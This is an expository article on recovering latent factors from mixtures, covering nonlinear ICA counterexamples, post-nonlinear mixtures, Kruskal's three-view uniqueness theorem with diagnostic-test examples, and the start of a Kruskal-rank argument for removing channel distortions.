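# Recovering latent factors from nonlinear mixtures through Kruskal rank, multiple views and simplex structure

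## What it means to recover latent factors from a mixture

A latent factor is a hidden variable that helps generate the observed data. Psychologists explain scores on many tests by a few abilities, and engineers explain the recordings of several microphones by the few people talking in the room. A mixing function f turns a vector of factors s = (s₁, …, s_d) into an observation x = f(s). The analyst sees many values of x but never sees s or f. Depending on the field, trying to recover s is called factor analysis, blind source separation or, if the analyst assumes that the factors are statistically independent, independent component analysis (ICA).

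When the same factors are measured in more than one way, each measurement is called a view. If electrodes (EEG) and magnetic sensors (MEG) both record a brain's response to one event, the two recordings are x⁽¹⁾ = f₁(s) and x⁽²⁾ = f₂(s), where the mixing functions f₁ and f₂ differ but the underlying activity s is the same. A factor is shared if it affects every view and private if it affects only one.

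Identifiability is the question of whether the factors can be recovered even in principle. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition: a model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. This is a property of the model, not of the estimation method, so where it fails, neither a better algorithm nor more of the same data will help. In their example, a program simulates a coin toss by drawing a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing heads if z is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is about 84% whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 5. These two settings fit the tosses equally well, however many there are.

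Different sets of latent factors can likewise produce the same distribution of x. Fit measures how well a model reproduces that distribution, so these sets have the same likelihood and the same score on held-out data. No measure of fit can distinguish them, even when the fit is perfect.

The strict definition is too demanding for factors, because swapping the labels of s₁ and s₂ makes no difference that matters. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) therefore uses identifiability up to an ambiguity, which is a set 𝒮 of permitted changes. Suppose f with factors s and f′ with factors s′ give the same distribution of observations. The model is identifiable up to 𝒮 if, for every such pair, the map f′⁻¹∘f from the first set of factors to the second belongs to 𝒮. The guarantee covers only values of s that occur, and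 it holds only if the true mixing function and factors belong to the classes that the theorem assumes.

### The linear case

The simplest mixing function is a matrix: x = As, where the entry a_ij gives the strength with which factor j enters measurement i. Take any invertible matrix Q of the right size. Then

x = As = (AQ)(Q⁻¹s),

so the matrix AQ with factors Q⁻¹s yields exactly the observations that A yields with s. Suppose A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and at some instant the signals of two speakers are s = (3, 1). Two microphones read x = (7, 4). Now let Q have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new matrix AQ has rows (2, 3) and (1, 2), the new factors are (s₁ − s₂, s₂) = (2, 1), and the product is again (7, 4). The same goes for every other instant. One of the "factors" is now the difference between two voices, which nobody in the room uttered, and the error of the fit is zero both times.

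*Learning Nonlinear Mixtures* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2019) explains the problem in terms of matrix factorisation. The observations form a matrix X, and the task is to factor X into a product AS. Even without noise, this factorisation is not unique unless one constrains A or S.

The classical constraint is that the factors are independent. This excludes the Q of the example, because s₁ − s₂ is correlated with s₂, but it does not exclude rotations if the factors are Gaussian. The density of a standard Gaussian vector is proportional to exp(−‖s‖²/2), which depends only on the length of s, and rotation preserves length. Hyvärinen and colleagues add a counting argument. The covariances fully determine a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, but there are only about n²/2 of them, too few to determine the n² entries of a mixing matrix. According to *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*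 (2026), the factors' distribution alone determines which rotations cannot be detected, and the competing descriptions have the "same observations, same normalized model, different latent axes".

If the factors are not Gaussian, rotating them can make them dependent. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that the points fill a square, and rotate the square by 45 degrees so that it stands on a corner. When the first new coordinate is at its largest, the second has to be zero, so the two are dependent and a test of independence would reject the rotation. Buchholz and colleagues restate the general theorem that if A is invertible and at most one of the independent factors is Gaussian, the observations determine the factors up to reordering and rescaling.

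The proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues starts with a standard rescaling, after which we can take A to be orthogonal. It then determines which orthogonal A can turn independent factors into independent outputs. If the outputs are independent, the mixed second derivatives of log p(x) vanish, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. That matrix also equals ADAᵀ, where D is diagonal and holds the second derivatives of the factors' own log densities. For non-Gaussian factors, the diagonal entries of D vary from place to place, and at some point they are all different. An eigenvalue decomposition with distinct eigenvalues is unique up to order and sign, so A can only permute the factors and flip their signs. For standard Gaussians, D is a multiple of the identity everywhere, so any orthogonal A gives independent outputs.

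No assumption of this type can remove the ambiguities that remain after the theorem. Forré (2026) describes them in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. Without changing the mixture, one can double a column of A and halve the matching factor, renumber the columns along with the factors, or move a constant from a factor into an overall offset.

### Grades of recovery

Theorems in this field differ as much in what they leave undetermined as in what they assume. To compare them, we return to the example of two speakers, now with ten microphones and a noisy machine in the corner.

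The strongest result normally possible is recovery up to reordering and scaling. Each output then carries one voice, but the speakers' original order and loudness remain unknown, and the sign may be flipped. One can still study what each coordinate responds to, because it corresponds to a single factor. With nonlinear mixing, each factor is usually recovered only up to an unknown invertible function of its own. Ehsandoust, Babaie-Zadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Blind Source Separation in Nonlinear Mixtures*, call the outcome a "nonlinear copy" of the factors. If that function is continuous, the ranking of values is either preserved or reversed, but statements such as "twice as much" no longer hold.

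The next grade is recovery up to an invertible linear map, or an affine map if there is also an unknown shift. The output is Qs + c, and every channel may contain both voices and the machine. No information is missing, and a linear readout of the output can compute anything that a linear readout of s could, up to a constant. But an individual coordinate has no meaning, because the choice of axes is arbitrary. *DSReg* (2026), a paper on learning the state variables of a simulated world, warns against confusing the two grades, because under a generic rotation each output mixes all the latent variables even though the representation is correct in the linear sense. A general Q also distorts distances and angles, which a rotation preserves.

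Recovering only a subspace is weaker still. Here the data determine the plane that the two voices jointly occupy within the ten-dimensional space of microphone readings. If the voices were the only sources and there were no noise, this would be equivalent to the previous grade, since coordinates on the plane would give the voices up to a linear map. With the machine running, it is weaker, because the analyst has to cancel the machine's sound to recover the voices, and that requires knowing which directions the machine occupies too. The analyst therefore knows which subspace a group of features acts in, but not yet what values they take. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that dimension reduction can find the right subspace even when the separate factors can't be recovered.

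The last grade is recovery up to an arbitrary invertible function of a block of factors. The output is a pair of numbers h(s₁, s₂), with h unknown. This grade isn't strictly weaker than recovering the subspace, because it does separate the voices from the machine. Within the block, however, it preserves no directions or distances, and a linear readout may not find either voice. We know only that the two numbers together determine the two voices and depend on nothing else. When the block contains all the factors, even this gives us almost no information. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) finds that deep latent variable models in general have this ambiguity, which consists of all smooth invertible maps of the latent space with smooth inverses.

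### Why unrestricted nonlinear mixing is hopeless

Independence is nearly enough to recover the factors in the linear case, but it helps almost not at all when f is an arbitrary smooth, invertible function. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted, and they constructed families of them. Later authors usually cite their 1999 journal article for this result.

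Georges Darmois gave the oldest construction in the early 1950s. For any two observed variables x₁ and x₂, it defines z as the rank of x₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, among cases with the same value of x₁. Since z is uniform on that scale for every value of x₁, it is independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, z) is therefore a set of independent components.

A small example shows how serious this is. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observations be x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. At s = (0.2, 0.3), x₁ = 0.5. Among all cases with x₁ = 0.5, s₂ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, so z = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Replacing x₁ by its rank among all values, here 0.125, makes both new variables uniform. The pair (0.125, 0.6) thus comes from the same distribution as the original factors, but its first member is a function of their sum. The mixture is linear, and linear ICA would have solved it. Recovery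 fails here only because the unmixing function can be any function.

If independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count as an independent component, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. For this reason, *Separation methods for nonlinear mixtures* (Jutten, Karhunen and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes finding independent components from finding the sources. It is always possible to find independent components of a nonlinear mixture, but they are not necessarily the sources.

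One might suspect that Darmois's trick works only because conditional ranks are such a contrived thing to compute. A second construction uses nothing stranger than a rotation. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent standard Gaussians, let r² = s₁² + s₂², and rotate each point about the origin by an angle α(r) that depends on its radius:

y₁ = s₁ cos α(r) − s₂ sin α(r)
y₂ = s₁ sin α(r) + s₂ cos α(r)

The map rotates each circle around the origin by an angle α(r) that varies with the radius r. In polar coordinates it sends (r, φ) to (r, φ + α(r)), which preserves both r and the area element r dr dφ. Since the density of s depends only on r, y has the same density as s, so y₁ and y₂ are also independent standard Gaussians.

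Take α(r) = 15° × r², which makes the map smooth everywhere, and the point s = (1.6, 1.2). Then r² = 4 and the angle is 60 degrees, so

y₁ = 1.6 × 0.5 − 1.2 × 0.866 = −0.239
y₂ = 1.6 × 0.866 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.986

Both new variables depend on both old ones, and the blend is not fixed, so a matrix can't undo it. If s₂ stays at zero and s₁ takes the values 1, 2 and 3, the angle is 15, 60 and 135 degrees, and y₁ is 0.97, 1.00 and −2.12. Equal increases in one true factor therefore barely change y₁ at first and then make it fall sharply.

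Gaussian factors are convenient here but not essential. Ehsandoust and colleagues apply the rotation to uniform factors on a square, turning only the points inside the largest disc that fits. They state that the map preserves area for any differentiable angle, but in general it does so only if the angle depends on the radius alone. For other distributions, the "rotated-Gaussian" construction in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) reshapes each factor into a Gaussian with a one-variable function, rotates, then reshapes back. So non-Gaussianity, which makes the factors recoverable when the mixture is linear, is not enough when f is unrestricted.

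Recovering the factors requires some restriction, and not every restriction is enough. Buchholz and colleagues compare two classes of mixing functions. Conformal maps, which preserve angles locally, are identifiable up to shifts, one common scale, reordering and sign. This result holds in three or more dimensions when the factors are independent, satisfy mild regularity conditions and include at most one Gaussian. Volume-preserving maps are not identifiable, even when the analyst knows the distribution of the factors. Buchholz and colleagues explain the difference by comparing conformal maps to a solid, which can only turn and shift, and volume-preserving maps to a fluid, which can swirl while keeping its volume.

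### Post-nonlinear mixtures and proportions

One restriction with a practical motive is the post-nonlinear mixture. The factors mix linearly, and then each output channel passes through an unknown invertible function of one variable, its distortion:

x_i = g_i(a_i1 s₁ + … + a_id s_d), or for short x = g(As).

This describes a linear process measured with imperfect instruments. Jutten and colleagues give the example of ion-sensitive chemical sensors, whose voltage follows the logarithm of a weighted sum of ion activities when the ions have equal charge. Taleb and Jutten (1999), in *Source separation in post-nonlinear mixtures*, turned to this model after proving that general nonlinear mixtures can't be separated without distortion. Solé-Casals and Jutten, in *Post-Nonlinear Mixtures and Beyond*, report that if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, post-nonlinear mixtures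 are separable with the same ambiguities as linear ones. The model excludes the stirring map, whose angle depends on both coordinates at once, because distortions that act on one channel at a time can't reproduce it.

But independence is often the wrong assumption. In a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths at each pixel, the factors may be the shares of soil, vegetation and water in that pixel. These shares cannot be independent, because more of one means less of the others. They lie in the probability simplex, the set of vectors whose entries are nonnegative and sum to one. With three materials, this is a triangle with a pure material at each corner. Yang and colleagues study this case under post-nonlinear distortion, since real sensors are not linear. The simplex constraint rules out many of the alternatives Q⁻¹s because they would have negative entries or the wrong sum.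 However, it fixes the corners only if the data also spread widely enough, which is called the sufficiently scattered condition.

Additional views can also substitute for independence. In suitable linear models, three views determine the factors up to reordering and scaling if the mixing matrices satisfy a condition on their Kruskal rank, a stricter version of ordinary rank.

### Infinite data and finite data

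Nearly all of these theorems are population results. They assume that the distribution of x is known exactly, as if from infinitely many samples, and concern whether it determines the factors. A finite-sample result describes how large the error is likely to be after n observations. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) also distinguishes exact identifiability from a weaker, asymptotic version that applies as the number of measured variables, rather than the number of samples, grows.

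Recovery in practice can fall far short of what a theorem predicts. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) considers mixtures where an extra observed variable, such as a time segment or a class label, makes the factors identifiable. The analysis gives a required sample size n proportional to 1/ε² for an error of ε, so error should fall as n to the power −0.5, and four times the data should halve it. This did not happen in Jiang's own simulations with trained networks. The first configuration in which error fell at all had an exponent of −0.0014, so the error hardly changed as n grew. Jiang attributes the gap to optimisation, which may well be right, but a user of the method would still have had the wrong factors.

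### Activations and feature dictionaries

The same problem arises in neural networks. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector of numbers, the activation h. Single entries of h are often hard to interpret, and many researchers assume that h is approximately a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, called a feature dictionary, in which each direction stands for some feature of the input. If the directions are the columns of a matrix D, this assumption can be written as h ≈ Dz, where most entries of z are zero for any given input. This is a linear mixture, and the entries of z are the latent factors.

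A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. Its first half computes z from h, its second half rebuilds h as Dz plus a constant, and training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active entries in z. As in the microphone example, Dz = (DQ)(Q⁻¹z), so accurate rebuilding alone cannot determine the dictionary. The choice has to depend on sparsity, because Q⁻¹z will usually have many nonzero entries where z had few.

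Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that this kind of dictionary learning is nearly the same model as ICA, except that it allows for noise and has more factors than measured dimensions. Having more factors than dimensions means D has no inverse, so even someone who knew D exactly would need sparsity to work out z. Whether sparse autoencoders trained on real networks learn the same dictionary on repeated runs is an empirical question. If they did, the result would concern the variables that make up the activations, not the factors that produced the input text or images, because the network itself acts as a second mixing function between those factors and the activations.

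## Kruskal rank and the three-view uniqueness theorem

A good linear fit leaves a matrix Q undetermined. One way to remove Q is to assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian. Another is to compare three views, using a theorem Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. The theorem can hold even when there are more factors than measurements in any one view, but it requires that the mixing matrices not be too redundant, as measured by a quantity now called the Kruskal rank.

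### Rank and Kruskal rank

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the size of its largest set of linearly independent columns, so one good set is enough. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, defines the Kruskal rank as the largest number r for which every set of r columns is independent. To see the difference, take a matrix whose first three columns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and vary the fourth:

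| Fourth column | Rank | Kruskal rank | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | Any three columns are independent |
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | Columns 1, 2 and 4 lie in one plane |
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | Columns 1 and 4 are equal |

The ordinary rank is the same in all three cases. The Kruskal rank never exceeds it, and the two are equal if all the columns are linearly independent.

Each column of a view's mixing matrix is the pattern that one factor produces in that view. If the Kruskal rank is 1, two factors produce the same pattern up to scale, and we cannot tell them apart from that view. If it is 2, any two patterns differ by more than scale, but some combination of two patterns matches a third. Later sections use Kruskal rank to remove unknown distortions and to decide when a sparse feature dictionary is unique.

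### The theorem

Kruskal's theorem is about a three-way array of numbers, or tensor. Such an array can hold the joint probabilities of three test results, for example, or the averages of products of three measurements. Let the three views have matrices A, B and C with R columns each, so that factor i leaves the patterns a_i, b_i and c_i. Their three-way product a_i ⊗ b_i ⊗ c_i is the array whose entry at position (u, v, w) is a_ui b_vi c_wi. Adding the products of all the factors gives

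T(u, v, w) = a_u1 b_v1 c_w1 + … + a_uR b_vR c_wR.

Write k_A, k_B and k_C for the Kruskal ranks. The theorem states that if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2,

then there is only one way to split T into R three-way products, apart from their order and the way each product's scale is shared among a_i, b_i and c_i.

The condition also guarantees that no sum of fewer than R products equals T. For some tensors, shorter sums can still come arbitrarily close. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, proved that this cannot happen here, even if the Kruskal ranks add up to only 2R + 1. The error of a model with too few factors therefore has a positive lower bound.

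Rhodes states the condition in terms of shortfalls. A view with Kruskal rank k falls short of the maximum by R − k, and the three shortfalls may total at most R − 2. One weak view is therefore tolerable if the others are strong enough. But if c₁ = c₂, the first two products add up to (a₁ ⊗ b₁ + a₂ ⊗ b₂) ⊗ c₁, and the bracketed sum is an ordinary matrix factorisation, which has many solutions. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) accordingly lists Kruskal ranks of at least 2 in all three views as necessary for uniqueness.

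The full inequality is sufficient but not necessary, since some decompositions that violate it are still unique. But the bound cannot be lowered in general, because some decompositions whose Kruskal ranks sum to 2R + 1 are not unique.

### Why two views are not enough

With two views, the sum of products is the matrix ABᵀ, and we can again insert Q and its inverse between the factors. Requiring the entries to be probabilities doesn't help much. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease and two tests are each right 80% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike. The tests err independently given a patient's true condition. Both are then positive in 34% of patients, both are negative in 34%, only the first is positive in 16%, and only the second is positive in 16%.

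Suppose instead that the first test is right 90% of the time and the second 72.5%. Both tests are still positive in (0.9 × 0.725 + 0.1 × 0.275)/2 = 34% of patients, and the other three entries are also unchanged, so we couldn't tell which description is true however many patients we tested.

A third test settles the matter. Let it also be right 80% of the time. Write S for the table of the first two tests over all patients, and S₊ for the part of it that comes from patients with a positive third test:

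S has rows (0.34, 0.16) and (0.16, 0.34)
S₊ has rows (0.26, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.08)

The matrix S₊S⁻¹ has rows (0.84, −0.16) and (0.16, 0.16). Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, which are the rates of positive third tests among the sick and the healthy. Its eigenvectors, scaled to sum to one, are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which are the chances of a positive and a negative first test in the same two groups. The calculation therefore recovers the accuracies from the tables alone. It also rules out the 90% description, because (0.9, 0.1) is not an eigenvector.

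This works because the table factors as S = ADBᵀ, where D is diagonal and holds the sizes of the two groups. Restricting the table to cases where the third test is positive multiplies each group's size by its positive rate on that test, so S₊ = AD₊DBᵀ with D₊ diagonal. B and D cancel in the product S₊S⁻¹, leaving AD₊A⁻¹. This is an eigenvalue decomposition, which is unique if the entries of D₊ all differ. It doesn't show which group is sick, so the analyst has to know something else, such as that the tests are right more often than wrong.

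Rhodes's proof of the general theorem starts from the same eigenvalue calculation. It applies directly when two of the matrices have independent columns and the third has a Kruskal rank of at least 2, so that the Kruskal ranks sum to at least 2R + 2. If two competing decompositions don't satisfy this condition, Rhodes multiplies the views by matrices that send chosen columns to zero. The remaining columns are independent in two of the views, so the calculation applies to them. From the result, Rhodes finds a group of columns that spans the same space in both decompositions. Removing that space leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, and induction on R completes the proof.

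### A hidden category

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, turned the theorem into a general statistical tool. Their latent factor is a category Z with R possible values, where value i has probability π_i. The three views are independent given Z. If p_i, q_i and r_i are the distributions of the three views in category i, then

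P(u, v, w) = π₁ p₁(u) q₁(v) r₁(w) + … + π_R p_R(u) q_R(v) r_R(w).

This is a sum of R three-way products, with one column per category in each view. (Allman and colleagues store the categories in rows, so they define Kruskal rank on rows.) Each column is a probability distribution and must sum to one, which fixes its scale, so the coefficient of each product must be π_i. If the Kruskal condition holds, the only remaining ambiguity is how the categories are labeled.

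The theorem recovers the size of each category and how each category affects each view, but not which category a given individual belongs to. In the example, a patient with one positive and two negative tests has a 20% chance of being sick, even when all the test accuracies are known exactly.

The views do not have to depend linearly on the factor, though the word "product" may suggest that they do. A category with R values can affect a view in at most R ways, each of which can be any probability distribution. The linearity comes from the law of total probability, which holds however the view was generated: the view's overall distribution is the weighted average of its distributions given each value of the category. An unknown invertible distortion of a view, even the stirring map, only renames the view's outcomes and does not change the hidden category.

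For views with continuous values, Allman and colleagues cut the range into intervals and apply Kruskal's theorem to the resulting table. They prove that three views are enough for any R if, within each view, the R distributions are linearly independent. Distributions can meet this condition even when their means are linearly dependent. For example, suppose a view is a single number, normally distributed with the same variance in every category but with mean 1, 2 or 3. The three means form a matrix with one row, whose rank is 1, but no weighted sum of two of the bell curves gives the third. Song, Anandkumar and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Multi-View Latent Variable Models*, use this fact to recover more categories than a view has dimensions.

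### Counting the views

Three views may be too few if they are coarse. A binary view has only two possible results, so its Kruskal rank is at most 2. With more than three binary views, the analyst can combine some of them. A pair of binary views has four possible results, so its Kruskal rank can be as high as 4, or R if R is smaller.

| Categories | Binary views | Grouping | Sum of Kruskal ranks | Required | Condition |
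| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 6 | Met |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 8 | Not met |
| 3 | 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 8 | Not met |
| 3 | 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 8 | Met |

The condition is not necessary, so the two cases that fail it need a separate argument. With three categories and three binary views, the model has 11 free numbers (two category sizes and nine positive rates), while a table of eight outcomes has only seven, so the data cannot determine the model. With four views, the model has 14 free numbers and the table has 15, so the count does not rule out recovery. However, Allman and colleagues cite an example from Leo Goodman's work in which the tables this model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many settings of the 14 numbers give the same table.

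Pairing two views can add information that neither provides alone. Suppose that the three categories have positive rates of 90%, 50% and 10% in both views. In a single view, the middle category is indistinguishable from an even blend of the other two. In the pair, the blend would give two positives 41% of the time, because (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, but the middle category gives two positives only 25% of the time. The three columns of the pair are therefore linearly independent.

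The sum of 8 for five views holds generically, which means for all settings of the model except a set of measure zero. The sum can fall below 8 mainly when two categories have the same positive rate in some view, and with three categories this is the only way it can. Sidiropoulos and Bro extended Kruskal's theorem to ℓ views, where the Kruskal ranks must sum to at least 2R + ℓ − 1. If all three positive rates differ in each of five binary views, the Kruskal ranks sum to 10, which is exactly the required minimum.

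For larger R, Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ R⌉ + 1 binary views are generically enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. A hundred categories would therefore need at most 15 views. Parameter counting shows that they need at least 11, so the bound can't be improved much.

All of these counts assume that R is known. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows when this assumption can be dropped. Here the views are repeated draws from the same distribution, like several words from a document on one topic. If every set of k topics is linearly independent, R topics are identifiable from n words per document when (k − 1)n ≥ 2R − 1, and the paper proves that this bound is the best possible. For even n, a slightly stronger condition rules out every competing explanation, including those with more topics. With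 ten topics and k = 7, documents of four words meet this stronger condition.

### Nearly equal columns and finite samples

Kruskal rank depends on whether columns are linearly dependent, but not on how close they are to being so. Two columns of length one at an angle of one degree have a Kruskal rank of 2, even though they are almost impossible to tell apart in a finite sample. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) therefore defines a robust Kruskal rank with a tolerance τ. It is the largest k for which every set of k columns has a smallest singular value of at least 1/τ. The smallest singular value is the shortest length a weighted sum of the columns can have when the squared weights add up to one. This value is about 0.012 for the two columns above, so their robust Kruskal rank is 2 only if τ is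 82 or more, and it is 1 when τ = 10.

Suppose the robust Kruskal ranks of T's factor matrices sum to at least 2R + 2, and the sum of R other products is within ε of T. Bhaskara and colleagues prove that if the columns have bounded length, the new columns must be close to the original ones after reordering and rescaling. Every factor matrix is recovered to within ε′ if ε is smaller than ε′ divided by a polynomial in R, τ, the column lengths and the dimensions of the views.

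The polynomial bound was hard to prove. Kruskal's original proof compares two matrices by counting, for each test vector, how many columns of each are perpendicular to it, and works down from large sets of columns to single ones. When equality is only approximate, each step down multiplies the error by about τ times the dimension, so the initial error would have to be exponentially small and the sample exponentially large. Bhaskara and colleagues found a different induction in which the error does not build up. For a fixed number of views, the number of samples needed to learn the categories is therefore polynomial in R, τ, the dimension and the inverse of the desired error.

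This is still far from a practical guarantee, because the polynomials are large and the running time of the accompanying algorithm is exponential in R². Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz list as an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition. Fast methods related to the eigenvalue calculation exist for the easier case, where the columns are independent in every view. The algorithm of Song and colleagues requires a sample size that grows with the square of the number of categories.

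### Continuous latent factors

Many latent factors, such as skill or the loudness of a voice, are continuous and not categories. Hu (2025), in *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models*, a paper from December of that year, starts with linear views, x⁽ʲ⁾ = M_j s + noise. The tensor now holds the average products of three measurements, one from each view. If the factors are independent with mean zero, and the noise in each view has mean zero whatever the values of the factors and the other noises, this average is

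E[x⁽¹⁾_u x⁽²⁾_v x⁽³⁾_w] = Σ_l (M₁)_ul (M₂)_vl (M₃)_wl E[s_l³].

Kruskal's theorem then gives the three mixing matrices up to order and scale. Three views with four measurements each can identify five factors, since 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 = 2 × 5 + 2. The mixing matrices and the factor distributions are identifiable even if the three views share one mixing matrix, although stacking the views then doesn't help and the five values for a given person can't be computed. E[s_l³] must not be zero, which excludes every symmetric distribution, including the Gaussian again and the uniform, which linear ICA can handle.

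Nonlinear views have no mixing matrix, so Hu instead uses an integral operator that turns the distribution of the factors into the distribution of a view. The operator's "signal rank" replaces the Kruskal rank. A view of L factors has signal rank k if k is the largest number such that, for any choice of k factors, a continuous, invertible recoding of the view gives k coordinates that each depend on only one of the chosen factors and perhaps on some of the remaining L − k. These coordinates must also preserve all information about the distribution of the k factors. In the linear example, a view could be recoded as s₁ + c₁s₅, s₂ + c₂s₅, s₃ + c₃s₅ and s₄ + c₄s₅, each with noise, so its signal rank is 4.

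If the signal ranks of three views sum to at least 2L + 2, Hu can pick one coordinate from the first view and one from the second that share only one factor. In the example, these could be s₁ + c₁s₅ and a blend of s₁ and s₂. Any dependence between them must then come from s₁.

Hu's theorem needs more than the rank condition. The factors must be independent, and one view must have full signal rank, so this part of the paper does not cover the case where every view lacks it. The theorem also assumes that a certain symmetric product of operators can be factored in only one way. This is the same uniqueness problem that arises with two views, and the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because replacing a continuous factor with its cube does not change the observations. Hu describes a full version of Kruskal's theorem for continuous factors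 as an open question.

### When the views are not independent given the category

Conditional independence is the most important premise in practice. Medical researchers use the three-view model to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when there is no perfect test to compare them with. They assume that once a patient's true condition is known, the result of one test carries no information about the others. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why this assumption fails. Different tests may measure the same biomarker, and all of them may work better on severe cases.

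As an extreme case, suppose that 10% of patients are sick and that the first two tests read the same biomarker and always agree. The biomarker is right 80% of the time, and so is an unrelated third test. The biomarker is positive in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of patients. It determines the first two results, so the three tests are independent given the biomarker. A two-category model therefore fits the data perfectly with the categories "biomarker positive" and "biomarker negative" rather than "sick" and "healthy".

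The Kruskal ranks sum to 6, so this is the only two-category model that fits. An analyst who assumes the two categories are sick and healthy will conclude that 26% of patients are sick, that the first two tests are never wrong, and that the third detects only 38% of cases. In fact, 10% are sick and each test detects 80% of cases. Data from more patients would make the analyst more confident without correcting these estimates. The theorem identifies the categories within which the views are independent, which may not be the ones the analyst intended.

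One can try to model the dependence by adding terms for pairs of tests or a random effect for each patient, as *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes. But with three binary tests and two categories, the model without dependence already uses all seven free numbers in the table. When Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) added a term for dependence in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, the model had more unknowns than the data could determine, and they needed an iterative algorithm to limit the number of parameters.

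Where possible, a better remedy is to treat the dependent tests as a single view. Allman and colleagues' result allows any dependence within a view, so the two biomarker tests can count as one view if the analyst has two more tests that work differently. They use the same idea for hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes over time and each observation depends on the current state. Successive observations are dependent, but given the state at one moment, the observations before, at and after that moment are three independent views.

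Saha, Bates and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning*, rely on the premise to estimate treatment effects when a hidden category influences both the treatment and the outcome. They need at least three measurements that are independent given the category. In data on smoking during pregnancy and birth weight, their method found a hidden variable with three values, which they interpret as socioeconomic classes. They argue that independence is often reasonable when the measurements come from different mechanisms, such as a patient's medical images, vital signs and clinical notes. Independence is questionable in that example, because the doctor who writes the notes has usually seen the vital signs.

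## How a Kruskal-rank condition removes unknown distortions

In Kruskal's theorem, extra views make a decomposition unique. Extra channels within a single view can do something similar for a post-nonlinear mixture x = g(As) with M channels and K factors. Classical methods try to remove each channel's unknown distortion by finding corrections that make the recovered factors independent. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *Provable Subspace Identification Under Post-Nonlinear Mixtures*, assume much less about the factors but need more channels than factors. Their proof depends on the Kruskal ranks of two matrices.

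### Linear relations among the channels

Suppose three weighing scales have pointers that move with the load in an unknown, nonlinear way. A parcel of weight s goes on the first scale, a parcel of weight t on the second, and then both together on the third. The loads are s, t and s + t, so A has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third load always equals the sum of the first two. The pointer readings usually satisfy no such linear relation, so the analyst can try to correct each scale separately until the corrected readings satisfy one.

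In general, if M is larger than K, the vector As stays in a K-dimensional subspace and satisfies M − K independent linear relations. Lyu and Fu therefore look for invertible functions f₁, …, f_M, one per channel, and a matrix Q with M rows and D = M − K columns such that

Qᵀf(x) = 0 for every observation x.

Each column of Q holds the weights of one relation. (This Q is unrelated to the invertible Q that caused the ambiguity in linear mixtures.) The columns must be perpendicular and have length one, which rules out Q = 0, and no entry may be zero. The functions must be invertible, since otherwise f = 0 would be a solution. We can call this the null-space criterion because the true relations form the null space of Aᵀ, the set of vectors v with Aᵀv = 0.

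The true inverses of the distortions satisfy the criterion. To find out whether other functions also do, let h_m = f_m∘g_m be the distortion that remains in channel m after correction. The correction has worked if every h_m is affine, meaning h_m(u) = c_m u + d_m with c_m ≠ 0.

For the scales, we can absorb the weights and signs of the relation into the functions, and the criterion becomes

h₁(s) + h₂(t) = h₃(s + t).

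If h₁ and h₂ both square their inputs, no h₃ can satisfy h₁(s) + h₂(t) = h₃(s + t), because s = 1 and t = 3 would require h₃(4) = 10, while s = t = 2 would require h₃(4) = 8. Differentiating the equation once in s and once in t rules out every other curved function. The left side becomes zero because neither term contains both variables, and the right side becomes h₃″(s + t), so h₃ is a straight line. Differentiating twice in s instead gives h₁″(s) = h₃″(s + t) = 0, and differentiating twice in t gives h₂″(t) = 0, so h₁ and h₂ are also straight lines.

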